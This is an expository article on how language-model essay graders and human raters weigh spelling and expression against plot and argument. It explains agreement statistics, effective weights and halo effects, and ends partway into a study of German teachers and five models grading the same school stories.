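# How language models weigh spelling and expression against plot and argument when they grade writing

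## How essays are graded and what it means for a criterion to carry weight

Automated essay scoring, the use of software to grade student writing, began in 1966 with Project Essay Grade, which predicted human raters' marks from word counts, sentence lengths and punctuation. For decades afterwards, testing organisations trained their systems on essays that people had already scored. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade without that training, so a teacher can now paste an essay and a marking scheme into a chat window and ask for a grade. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies, up to August 2025, that compared LLM grades with human ones. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of them and GPT-3.5 in 22, so much of the evidence concerns models that are now several generations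 old.

Some researchers have found that LLMs' overall grades follow spelling, punctuation and polished expression more closely, and plot or argument less closely, than teachers' grades do. Others report results that suggest the opposite. They disagree about weight, meaning how strongly differences in one aspect of writing affect the overall grade.

Take two invented stories by thirteen-year-olds about a missed boat. The first:

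> The storm had torn the last boat from its mooring before Mara reached the harbour, and nobody could leave the island until morning. She stepped unhurriedly into the boat and rowed to the mainland. There she telephoned her brother, who was sitting beside her. They agreed that it had been a wonderfully calm night.

The second:

> Mara mist the last bote becaus she ran back for her brothers inhaler. The storm was comming so they hid in the lighthous. In the nite he coud not breeth. She gave him the inhaler and he got beter. If she had cort the bote he wuld have dyed.

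The first story has no spelling mistakes, but its plot contradicts itself three times. The second has more than a dozen misspellings in about fifty words, but every event in it follows from an earlier one. The first would score higher on a spelling test, and the second would score much higher in a lesson on how to build a story. Most school grades cover both skills, so which story scores higher depends on how much each skill counts.

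### Rubrics, and two ways of using them

Examiners usually try to settle such questions with a rubric, a written list of the criteria and score levels that raters must apply. A criterion is one aspect of writing that gets its own score, such as plot logic or spelling. Some researchers call it a trait.

Raters using holistic scoring give one grade for the whole text. ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, uses a holistic rubric with six levels. Raters using analytic scoring give a separate score for each criterion. ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, has scores for six criteria, from cohesion to grammar, each on a scale of 1 to 5 in half points. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested models on both collections in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. Of the 65 studies Li and colleagues gathered, 37 used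 analytic rubrics and 26 used holistic ones.

When an essay has analytic scores, a formula can combine them into an overall score, or the rater can give the overall score directly as a separate judgement. ENEM, the Brazilian national exam, uses a formula that adds up the scores for five competencies, each worth at most 200 points. Sunkavalli (2026) gave practice essays for this exam to twelve models in *LLM Judges as Raters*. A formula makes the intended weights explicit. Without one, nobody has written the weights down, and a researcher has to infer them from the scores.

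### What an LLM grader receives and returns

An LLM grader is a large language model prompted or trained to score texts. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) describes a recent and fairly typical set-up, in which 22 models, including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, scored essays from ASAP 2.0. Each request began by stating that the model was an expert essay rater and should use only the rubric provided. The official rubric and the essay followed, with an instruction to assign one whole number from 1 to 6. The model had to reply with a JSON object, which is structured text that a program can read, with separate fields for the score and a one-sentence rationale. Where the server software allowed it, the server blocked output that would break this format. Otherwise, a parser searched the reply for a usable score.

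A prompt like this doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. In the ASAP 2.0 rubric, "outstanding critical thinking" belongs to the top level and "pervasive errors" to the bottom one. An essay can have both, and the rubric has no rule for weighing one against the other.

Prompts differ in how much they spell out. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) used a few sentences and a list of ten criteria. Kucia and colleagues compared a short prompt, which gave only the names of the criteria and the scale, with one that contained the full rubric. With the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B's scores were closer to the human scores on ASAP 2.0 but further from them on the six criteria of ELLIPSE. Researchers also choose whether to send one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses single-criterion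 requests as its main condition because they guard against the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences the scores for others.

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable next piece of text every time, apart from small technical variations. At higher settings it samples from the possible next pieces, so the same essay can get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Sunkavalli set the temperature to 0.7 and had each model score each essay at least three times.

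### Surface features and content

Surface features are properties of a text's language, such as spelling, punctuation, grammar, vocabulary and sentence style. Content is what the text says and how its parts fit together, including plot, argument, evidence and the development of ideas.

Writing teachers have an older pair of terms for nearly the same distinction. Higher-order concerns involve the whole text, such as the development and organisation of ideas. Lower-order concerns are local matters of form, such as grammar, usage and punctuation. Kucia and colleagues credit the distinction to a 1984 guide by Reigstad and McAndrew for people who train writing tutors. The guide used it to set the order of work, since a student gains little from fixing the commas in a paragraph that the next draft will drop. "Lower-order" therefore means "deal with this later" and does not specify how many points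 the commas are worth. In their own analysis, Kucia and colleagues classify content, organisation and cohesion as higher-order, and language, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions as lower-order.

Spelling and plot sit clearly on opposite sides of the line. Several other criteria do not.

Vocabulary is the first difficulty, because word choice affects what an essay says as well as how it is expressed. *AI SCORE Informative Writing Rubric* (Goldman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) puts word choice under style, alongside sentence variety, and asks for precise and appropriate words. But "murdered" makes a different claim about an event than "killed" does, and a student who never uses the word "inflation" in an essay on inflation will struggle to argue anything. Sentence variety also affects content, though less so. Joining two short sentences with "although" adds variety, but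 it also states a relation between two ideas.

Cohesion is harder still, because the usual evidence for it is a handful of linking words. Smarter Balanced, an American testing consortium, counts transitions under organisation and purpose in its *Argumentative Performance Task Writing Rubric* (2022), reasoning that they clarify how ideas are related. But a student can also put "therefore" between two unrelated sentences, which makes them look cohesive when they aren't.

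There is some evidence that models, too, process cohesion partly as a matter of form. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 small open-weight base models, meaning models with at most about 10 billion parameters that anyone can download and that have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity on good exam answers and on versions made worse on one criterion, and treated the average difference as that criterion's "direction". Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. Cohesion was closer to grammar (0.39) than to the relevance of the argument (0.08). Vocabulary was also closer to grammar (0.49) than to argument relevance (0.31), but the gap was smaller. Each direction was calculated from at most a dozen pairs of answers, so the exact values are not very reliable.

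Length doesn't fall clearly under either expression or argument. An essay may be long because the student developed three reasons instead of one, or because the student said one thing three times. Human raters reward length strongly either way. On ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.73 between essay length and human scores, compared with a median of 0.42 for the scores of 18 open-weight models. The weaker correlation could make the models better or worse graders, depending on what the extra words contain, which word count doesn't measure.

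### Four findings that sound alike

A report that a model "focuses on spelling" may mean that the model agrees with humans better on spelling than on plot, that it scores spelling more severely, or that its scores change more in response to spelling errors. It may also mean that spelling largely determines the model's overall scores, which is the only one of these four findings that concerns weight.

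Agreement is how closely two raters' scores match. The usual statistic for it is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

O_ij is the number of essays that got score i from the human and score j from the model. E_ij is the number expected if the same two sets of scores were paired at random, and K is the number of score levels. The squared term penalizes large misses more heavily. On a six-level scale, the penalty is 1/25 for a miss by one point and 9/25 for a miss by three. A perfect match gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Rangel and Davalos take 0.70 as the threshold for operational use and 0.745 as the level of agreement between human raters on ASAP 2.0. The best open-weight model they tested, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.85.

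Correlation is a looser measure than kappa. A model that grades every essay two points below the teacher correlates perfectly with the teacher but has a much lower kappa. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading correlation as agreement.

A model could match a teacher's spelling scores exactly and still ignore spelling in the overall grade, so high agreement on a criterion doesn't show how much weight the model gives it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can agree on individual attributes while disagreeing overall, though it used chatbot answers instead of student essays. In the study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes such as clarity or correctness. Even where two models preferred different answers overall, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (a figure that leaves out two models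 whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers). For example, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which home workout plan was better, but all 19 found the same plan more specific. Agreement was lower on factual accuracy, which matters a great deal to the overall choice. Models that disagreed overall also disagreed on accuracy about a third of the time.

Severity is how low a rater scores on average compared with a reference. It doesn't show how much weight a criterion carries, because taking one point off every essay's grammar score lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points below the human raters on ELLIPSE's five-point scale, and cohesion only 0.12 below. Kucia and colleagues took the harshness, together with low agreement on grammar, as a sign that the model focuses heavily on formal correctness,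 but these results don't establish that. Severity also varies from model to model in ways that have little to do with how well the model ranks essays. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's audit, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, differed in severity by up to 219 points on ENEM's 1000-point scale, while their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sensitivity is how much a score changes when someone changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest the same. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes a test of an LLM-based scoring system's sensitivity to spelling, in which researchers added spelling errors to responses. The average score barely changed until about 30% of all characters were wrong, and it dropped slightly at 35%. This result suits that assessment because its designers want students not to worry about spelling.

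A criterion's weight is close to the grader's sensitivity to it, but weight also depends on how much real students vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader takes off 0.05 points for each misspelling per hundred words and a full point for a plot that contradicts itself. A contradictory plot then lowers the grade twenty times as much as one misspelling per hundred words. Suppose also that the standard deviation in spelling is 8 misspellings per hundred words, and that one student in twenty writes a contradictory plot. Spelling contributes a variance of (0.05 × 8)² = 0.16 to the grades, and plot contributes 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the two are unrelated, spelling accounts for 77% of the variance in these students' grades.

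### Three ways to estimate weight

The simplest method is to correlate each criterion with the overall score and see which correlation is highest. Seßler and colleagues did this for teachers and models. It requires only the scores, but it gives misleading results when the criteria correlate with each other. In student writing they nearly always do, because students who read a lot tend to spell well and to plot well. If a teacher grades on plot alone, in a class where spelling and plot correlate at 0.6, the spelling scores will also correlate at 0.6 with the overall grade, even though the teacher gave spelling no weight.

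Regression is meant to fix this problem by finding the coefficients that best predict the overall score from all criteria together. Each coefficient then shows how much the overall score differs when answers differ on one criterion and are equal on the others. The method works very well when raters actually add up points. *Autorubric* (2026) used it to recover how many points each criterion was given when teaching assistants marked student answers. On three of four questions, the recovered values were close to 1 or 2 points per criterion and explained at least 98.5% of the variance in scores. They explained 54% on the fourth question, where the assistants had judged thirteen students' answers as a whole and given them full marks without ticking any criterion.

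Cao and colleagues used a variant for overall choices between two answers. The weights were stable within each model (reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when they split the data in half) but differed clearly between models. Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B put more on empathy than on correctness. The researchers say these weights describe a model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

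Correlated criteria are also a problem for regression, though a less visible one. The coefficients are still right on average, but they become unstable from sample to sample. For two standardised criteria that correlate at r, the coefficient of the first is (r₁ − r·r₂) / (1 − r²), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two criteria with the overall score. If plot and spelling correlate at 0.9, and the overall score correlates at 0.90 with plot and 0.88 with spelling, the coefficients are 0.57 for plot and 0.37 for spelling. Swapping the 0.90 and the 0.88, a change that a few different essays could cause, swaps the coefficients too. A researcher with a small sample would therefore conclude that plot matters most or that spelling does, depending on which students were in it.

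Regression coefficients can also be misleading if the grader responds to something that is not among the criteria, such as length, because its influence then appears in the coefficient of whichever criterion correlates with it. Another problem is that a rater who likes an essay may raise its criterion scores to fit that overall judgment, in which case the coefficients show how the rater justified the grade rather than what caused it.

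Controlled edits avoid the problem of correlated criteria because the researcher changes one criterion and holds the others fixed. For example, they could correct every misspelling in the lighthouse story, change nothing else, and submit both versions. If the grade rises from 3 to 5, spelling was worth two points on that text. Huang and colleagues made their worsened answers in a similar way. They had Llama 3.3 70B lower each of 26 high-scoring answers from a Taiwanese university test of English to a poor level on a single criterion, while keeping the other criteria, the meaning and the length (within 10%) constant. Two trained raters then checked every result.

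That check was necessary because edits usually change more than they are meant to. If an edit makes the grammar bad enough, the argument becomes unintelligible, so the edit has damaged the content too. Content edits are even harder to isolate than spelling edits. Nobody can mend the plot of the rowing-boat story without writing new sentences, which bring their own vocabulary and length. There is also no common unit for misspellings and plot contradictions, so an experimenter who compares ten misspellings with one small plot hole has partly chosen the result in advance. Finally, an edit measures sensitivity only on the texts that were edited. Working out the weight of each feature also requires knowing how much ordinary essays differ on it, and showing that a model gives spelling too much weight requires human grades for the same edited texts.

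### The effective weight of a criterion

Even when a formula adds up criterion scores, the weight it assigns to a criterion can differ from that criterion's influence on the result. Specialists in educational measurement call the first the nominal weight and the second the effective weight.

Let the overall score be T = Σ w_k x_k, where x_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its stated weight. The share of criterion k in the differences between overall scores is

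effective weight of k = w_k Cov(x_k, T) / Var(T)

Cov is the covariance, which is large when two quantities vary a lot and vary together, and Var is the variance. The shares always add up to 1 because T is the sum of the w_k x_k, and the variance of T is its covariance with itself. Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, trace the definition to a 1970 review by Wang and Stanley. A criterion's share rises with its stated weight, the spread of its scores, and its covariances with the other criteria.

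In this invented example, a teacher and a model score five essays on spelling and plot. The two graders agree on every spelling score. Each adds the spelling and plot scores to get a total, so the two criteria have equal stated weights.

| Essay | Spelling (both) | Plot, teacher | Total, teacher | Plot, model | Total, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
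| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

The teacher's plot scores and spelling scores each have a variance of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The totals therefore have a variance of 4, so each criterion has an effective weight of 2/4, or 50%.

The model gives every plot a 4 except the best one, so its plot scores have a variance of only 0.16. The variance of its totals is 2.56, the covariance of spelling with the total is 2.2, and that of plot with the total is 0.36. Spelling therefore has an effective weight of 2.2/2.56 = 86%, and plot has 0.36/2.56 = 14%. As a result, essay E, which is well spelled but has a poor plot like the rowing-boat story, ties with essay D, which has the best plot. Essay A, the counterpart of the lighthouse story, drops to last place, behind B, whose plot the teacher thought the worst in the set. Spelling carries this much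 weight because the model gives nearly every plot the same score, not because it prefers spelling in any ordinary sense.

Something similar happened with Colorado's school ratings. For high schools, the formula assigns 40% of the weight to students' growth, 30% to their achievement and 30% to their readiness for work and college. Shear and Nath computed the effective weights for 420 schools and found 28.7% for growth and 38.8% for achievement. Growth, which officials meant to count most, had the smallest effective weight, mainly because achievement varied nearly three times as much between schools.

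LLM graders bunch their scores. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, 97% of the open-weight models' overall scores were a 2, 3 or 4, against 85% of the human ones. Bunching changes the relative weight of the criteria if it affects some more than others, as it did in the scores Kucia and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 70B. On DREsS, a set of essays by learners of English, the model's content scores under the short prompt had 71% of the spread of the human scores, and its language scores had 91%. Adding them up would give language more weight relative to content than it has in the human scores. On ELLIPSE under the full-rubric prompt, grammar had 54% of the human spread and cohesion 83%, so a total would give grammar less weight relative to cohesion. Both inferences assume that the criteria correlate about equally in the model's scores and the human ones.

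When criteria correlate, they share part of the variance in T, and the effective weight formula splits that part equally between them by convention. In the example above, spelling alone accounts for 78% of the variance in the model's totals and plot alone for 6%, while the remaining 16% is shared. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proved that a component's unique contribution can be defined unambiguously only if the components are uncorrelated. The formula also requires the overall score to be a sum of the criterion scores. When a rater gives the overall score directly, the nearest equivalent is the Pratt index, which multiplies each standardised regression coefficient by the criterion's correlation with the overall score. With the correlations from the regression example, the index gives 61% for plot and 39% for spelling, but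 it is unstable because the coefficients are.

A criterion's effective weight also depends on the set of essays being graded. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) breaks down a Korean rubric of 16 criteria. On one of them, whether the register suits the genre, LLM-written essays received the maximum in 70 of 72 ratings, so the criterion could barely distinguish those essays from one another. When student essays are included, it accounts for 3.47 points of the LLM essays' lead.

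An obvious remedy for unequal spreads is to standardise the criteria, so that all have the same variance before they are added up. In Colorado this would bring growth back to 40.7%. But when a criterion's spread is small because the rater could hardly tell the texts apart, standardising can amplify noise. A component's share of the noise can also be larger than its share of the signal. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) gives a constructed example of a test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four written answers, where the written part has 42% of the effective weight in the variance of true ability and 68% in the variance of error. Standardising the model's scores in the table above would give plot its 50% back, but that weight would rest entirely on the single point by which the model preferred essay D.

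## How human raters weigh spelling against content

People who complain that LLM graders overrate spelling assume that human raters put content first. In overall grades they mostly do, although it depends on who is grading. But when raters score argument or plot separately, misspellings often lower that score too, even when raters are told to judge only content.

### Readers without a rubric

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by American college freshmen, with nine possible grades. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers gave them no common standard because they wanted to see how educated people grade without one. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.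 The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variance in another's.

More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to a single reader. Diederich and colleagues studied the rest with factor analysis, which here groups readers whose grades rise and fall together, and found five "schools of thought". These schools didn't simply match the professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Mendelsohn and Cumming's *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions* summarises a 1964 account of the same ratings, which traced most of the variation to three factors: the clarity and development of ideas, errors in language use, and organisation. Errors were thus one of the main things that divided these readers, and averaging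 the grades of all 53 would hide the division.

### Content and organisation in the overall grade

Freedman's 1979 study is the best-known direct test of content against mechanics. *Organisational quality of ESL argumentative essays* (Vögelin and colleagues, 2020) describes its design. Freedman rewrote student essays to be strong or weak in content, organisation, sentence structure and mechanics. To weaken the organisation, for example, she put three wrong paragraph breaks on each 250-word page, separated main ideas that belonged together, and deleted transitions. This produced 96 essays, twelve versions on each of eight topics, which twelve teachers scored on a four-point holistic scale. Content and organisation affected the scores most. Mechanics and sentence structure mattered less, and Mendelsohn and Cumming add that the effect of these two depended on how well organised the essay was.

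The result depends partly on how bad Freedman made the weak versions, as in any experiment with edited texts. Organisation, as she varied it, was also partly a surface feature, since a reader can see a missing paragraph break without following the argument. Vögelin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ruegg and Sugiyama in which raters judging organisation paid more attention to the number of paragraphs and linking words than to the flow of ideas. Freedman's teachers may therefore have been responding partly to visible signs of organisation, but this problem doesn't affect the finding for content.

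Studies of unaltered essays found similar results. Mendelsohn and Cumming describe one from 1984 in which Breland and Jones compared twenty English professors' holistic and analytic ratings of more than 800 test essays. Overall organisation, supporting material and noteworthy ideas mattered most, and syntax and vocabulary mattered less. In another, from 1980, Freedman and Pringle examined over 200 papers from third-year university courses and found that supporting detail was by far the most significant factor in the grade. These results are correlational, like those Seßler and colleagues later obtained for teachers' grades of German school stories, so they can't fully separate criteria that go together in student writing. Freedman's experiment could separate them, so the agreement between the two kinds of study is more convincing than either alone.

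Not every group of readers puts content or organisation first, however. Mendelsohn and Cumming asked 26 members of staff at a Canadian university to rank eight essays from best to worst. The essays, written by engineering students whose second language was English, had similar ideas but different combinations of good and bad language and organisation. One was well organised but badly written. Instructors of English as a second language gave it an average rank of 3.3, and English professors 4.1. Engineering professors ranked it 6.9, level with the essays that were bad in both respects. When the same people ranked the essay again some months later, the averages were 3.9, 4.3 and 6.2. Only seven engineering professors took part, but the gap was large and appeared both times.

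Mendelsohn and Cumming also interviewed the raters about their criteria after the first ranking. Of the 21 raters whose answers could be compared with their rankings, only 14 had ranked the essays in line with the priority they stated. Asking teachers how much they weigh spelling is therefore a poor substitute for looking at their grades.

### How misspellings lower the score for content

An overall grade that falls with bad spelling isn't necessarily biased, because most rubrics count spelling. But if two versions of a text make the same argument and the one with worse spelling gets a lower score for argument, the difference comes from a halo effect.

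Researchers have known for sixty years that language errors can lower the grades human raters give for content. In experiments published in 1966 and 1967, Scannell and Marshall had raters grade versions of a history essay on content alone. The versions differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. According to *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues, 2021), versions with more than three spelling errors per 100 words received lower grades than cleaner ones. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) used two texts similar to the two boat stories. One was well written but didn't address the required content, and the other addressed it but was full of errors. Even with a rubric, raters gave the well-written text a high score for content and the other a low one.

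Jansen and colleagues measured the effect of spelling and punctuation errors on each grading criterion separately. Their 51 raters were trainee teachers of English from the universities of Kiel and Basel. Each read four argumentative essays of 450 to 465 words by upper-secondary students, two strong and two weak. The researchers had prepared two versions of every essay, one with a single spelling or punctuation error per 100 words (about 5 in total) and one with seven (about 32). They took these rates from the averages in the collection the essays came from, so a teacher might meet the same contrast in a real class. Each trainee read one strong and one weak essay with few errors, and the other two with many. The trainees first gave each essay an overall grade on a six-level scale, then scored seven criteria on four-level scales.

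Jansen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 66 other trainees to test a remedy. Before grading, 30 of them read a sentence saying that, according to research, spelling errors strongly influence teachers' judgments of text quality. The other 36 read only a request to judge in a balanced and fair way.

The table gives the results as standardised differences (d), where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the scores. The last column shows how much smaller the effect of spelling was in the group with the warning.

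| Score | Effect of spelling, 51 trainees | Effect of spelling, 66 trainees | Reduction through the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.87 | 1.11 | not significant |
| Spelling and punctuation | 2.52 | 3.08 | not significant |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.67 | 0.40 (not significant) |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Support of arguments | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
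| Grammar | 0.86 | 1.66 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Vocabulary | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| Task completion | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Scores for grammar and vocabulary fell most, which is perhaps understandable, since a misspelled word can look like a wrong word or a wrong ending. The effect on support of arguments is harder to justify. The average score for it fell from 2.84 to 2.64 in the first experiment, although every example and reason was the same.

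These small losses add up. If a school totaled the seven criterion scores with equal weights, the version with many errors would lose 3.39 points out of 28, based on the averages from the first experiment. Only 1.40 of those points come from the spelling scale. The other 1.99 come from the six criteria that aren't meant to measure spelling, so spelling errors would lower the total by more than twice as much as the rubric's designers intended.

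Spelling still mattered less than the general quality of the essay. In the first experiment, strong essays scored 1.49 points higher than weak ones on the overall scale, while correctly spelled versions scored 0.67 higher than misspelled ones. The gap between strong and weak essays doesn't measure content alone, though, because the strong essays also had better grammar and vocabulary. The trainees' scores for strong and weak essays differed most on those two criteria.

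The warning reduced the effect of spelling on scores for support of arguments, vocabulary and task completion, but made no significant difference to the other three criteria or to the overall grade. Jansen and colleagues suggest that trainees had a clearer idea of what to look for in the criteria where the warning helped. With about 30 people in each group and a one-sided test for each criterion, the pattern could also be partly due to chance. Jansen and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Heitzmann and colleagues in which prompts alone tended to make teachers' diagnoses worse.

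### Halo effects in unaltered texts

An experiment with four essays does not show how large the effect is across ordinary student work. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026), Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues examined 34 unaltered stories by Swiss sixth-graders in their fourth year of English. The pupils had retold a picture story about a family meal and invented an ending. Two hundred trainee primary teachers each scored four of the stories on nine criteria, and two trained experts had already scored all 34. For each criterion, the researchers predicted the trainees' scores from the experts' scores on all nine criteria. Without a halo effect, only the experts' score for that same criterion should help the prediction.

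Spelling had a significant effect on seven of the other eight criteria, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.28. With the other expert scores held constant, a story whose spelling was one standard deviation better scored 0.14 standard deviations higher for level of detail, 0.21 higher for cohesion and 0.28 higher for vocabulary. Vocabulary also affected seven criteria, with coefficients from 0.15 to 0.32. Punctuation weakly affected four.

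The criterion closest to plot is coherence, which covers whether the storyline is complete and makes sense. The experts' coherence scores predicted the trainees' coherence scores with a coefficient of 0.13, and the experts' vocabulary scores predicted them with a coefficient of 0.15, so the trainees' scores for plot followed the pupils' vocabulary about as closely as the plot itself. The coefficient for spelling was 0.12, which was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The simple correlations between the trainees' and experts' scores were 0.60 for vocabulary, 0.56 for spelling and 0.34 for coherence, so human graders can also agree with experts much less on plot than on spelling.

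Some of this may not be bias. One of the weakest stories begins "The fater and the mater food, dont the Kid ried a Book", and language this garbled may keep a reader from finding the plot. Errors in the experts' scores could also exaggerate the effect. If the experts judged coherence less reliably than vocabulary, the regression would attribute some of coherence's influence to vocabulary. But raters can separate spelling from content better than this. The experts gave another story, which opens with "It wose six o'clock", the top score of 4 for detail and 2.5 for spelling.

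A larger study suggests that the problem is milder in older students' work. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,300 judgments by 315 German and Swiss trainee teachers of English, who graded argumentative essays by upper-secondary students. The essays were drawn at random from a large collection. Language quality influenced the scores for content and structure, and content influenced the scores for language quality and structure. All these biases were much weaker than the link between each criterion's score and the essay's actual quality on that criterion. This is a better result than the one for coherence in the Swiss stories, perhaps because upper-secondary essays are easier to understand and their arguments easier to judge apart from the language.

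Human spelling scores also reflect more than spelling, because halo effects can run from content to language. Vögelin and colleagues had 53 trainees score essays with and without paragraph breaks and suitable linking words. The trainees gave the better organised versions higher scores on every criterion, including spelling, and the effect was stronger for weak essays.

### Trainees, teachers and exam raters

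Most of these experiments used trainee teachers, while the human scores in model comparisons often come from practising teachers or trained exam raters. Most of the Swiss trainees (77%) had never assessed an English text before. There is little evidence that experienced teachers are less biased. When Jansen and colleagues reviewed the question, they knew of no study that had shown a difference between trainee and experienced teachers in judging student texts. In the study by Lohmann and colleagues, trainees who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to be less accurate. Those who spent more time and switched back and forth between essays were more accurate.

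*Writing Inside the Box*, a Dutch master's thesis, is one of the few studies of practising teachers using a rubric. Five teachers scored 45 English texts by secondary students. Certain kinds of language mistakes were associated with lower scores for structure and content, but no kind predicted any score other than the language score, and an average number of mistakes had a fairly small effect on that score. This could mean that the teachers separated the criteria well and that students who made more mistakes also wrote weaker content. But a study of 45 texts could easily miss a halo effect as small as those in the Swiss stories.

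Second-language texts usually contain more spelling errors, and teachers pay more attention to errors in these texts. The trainee studies therefore apply more directly to a collection such as ELLIPSE, whose writers are learning English, than to Brazilian students' ENEM essays. But halo effects also occur in first-language writing. Trüb and colleagues summarise work by Lai and colleagues on middle-school students' science texts. Halo effects influenced the scores for organisation most and the scores for writing conventions least.

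Exam programmes train their raters and check them for halo effects, which probably helps. The two experts in the Swiss study had trained intensively, and their agreement on the nine criteria ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. A statistical analysis of their ratings found no sign of a halo effect, although it could have missed a mild bias that both experts shared. Exam raters also work under different conditions from trainees in a seminar. *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments* (Gardiner, 2004) describes a long-standing objection to holistic scoring in large exams, which is that raters read hastily and let their first impression decide the score. A first impression can take in misspellings from the first line, but it may miss a contradiction in the plot that only appears at the end.

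Training and a shared rubric make raters more consistent. Rangel and Davalos report a kappa of 0.745 for the human raters of ASAP 2.0, and since kappa can't exceed the correlation, their scores correlated at least that strongly. In the 1961 study, where readers had no rubric, the correlation was 0.31. But agreement between raters doesn't rule out a halo effect. If two raters both take half a point off the argument score because of bad spelling, they will agree more closely than if only one does.

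### Human scores as the standard for models

A model's score can therefore differ from a human score without the model being wrong. Suppose a model gives the lighthouse story a higher plot score than a teacher does. The model may have missed a weakness in the plot, or the misspellings may have put the teacher off. Kappa doesn't show which happened. To find out, a researcher can correct the spelling and have both grade the story again. If only the teacher's plot score rises, the misspellings had lowered the teacher's original score.

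A model may follow spelling more closely than teachers do. If the teachers' content scores already include a penalty for misspellings, the model is further from the rubric than it is from the teachers, and matching the teachers would still leave some unintended weight on spelling.

A model trained on human scores learns the raters' bias, because training rewards it for reproducing those scores. If raters score the support of arguments 0.20 points lower when a text has many misspellings, as the trainees in Jansen and colleagues' study did, a model that copies this penalty will predict their scores better than one that ignores spelling. More essays scored by the same kind of rater won't fix this, because averaging removes random errors but not a bias that most raters share. A model that only receives a prompt hasn't learned from those particular scores, but a developer who tries several prompts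 and keeps the one that agrees best with human raters may still select for the same penalty.

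## Teachers and five models grading the same German school stories

Seßler and colleagues had 37 German teachers and five language models grade the same 20 school stories. Every grader gave each story an overall score and scores on nine criteria, such as plot and spelling, so the researchers could check which criteria the overall scores followed most closely. They concluded that teachers rely mainly on a story's content, while GPT-4o relies more on its language. Their data give some support to the claim about spelling, but hardly any to the idea that GPT-4o neglects plot.

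### The stories, the criteria and the prompt

The pupils wrote the stories for assessments at two secondary schools, a Gymnasium (the academic type) and a Realschule (the intermediate type). Ten pupils in Year 7 based theirs on Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, and ten in Year 8 used Edward Hopper's paintings *Nighthawks* and *Gas*.

The criteria came from teachers' comments on similar essays, and a specialist in German teaching then refined them. Five concern content: headline, introduction, main part, conclusion and plot logic. The main part should build suspense and contain a turning point, whereas plot logic only requires that the plot have no logical breaks. A dull story can therefore score well on plot logic, but the self-contradictory story about the rowing boat should not. The researchers class the other four as language: imagery and description, direct speech and inner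 monologue, expression and sentence structure, and spelling and punctuation. Direct speech is a borderline case, since writers also use dialogue to advance the plot.

Graders scored each criterion from 1 ("not true at all") to 6 ("fully applies"). They judged the overall score separately, without using a formula. The researchers asked each teacher to grade three stories. Between three and seven teachers scored each story, and the researchers averaged their scores.

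The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (which the study calls GPT-4), o1-preview, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers gave them all the same short prompt, which listed the criteria but included no graded examples. They told each model that it was a teacher and that the writer was 13, and asked for only a number from 1 to 6 for each criterion. Every model graded every story ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers averaged the ten scores.

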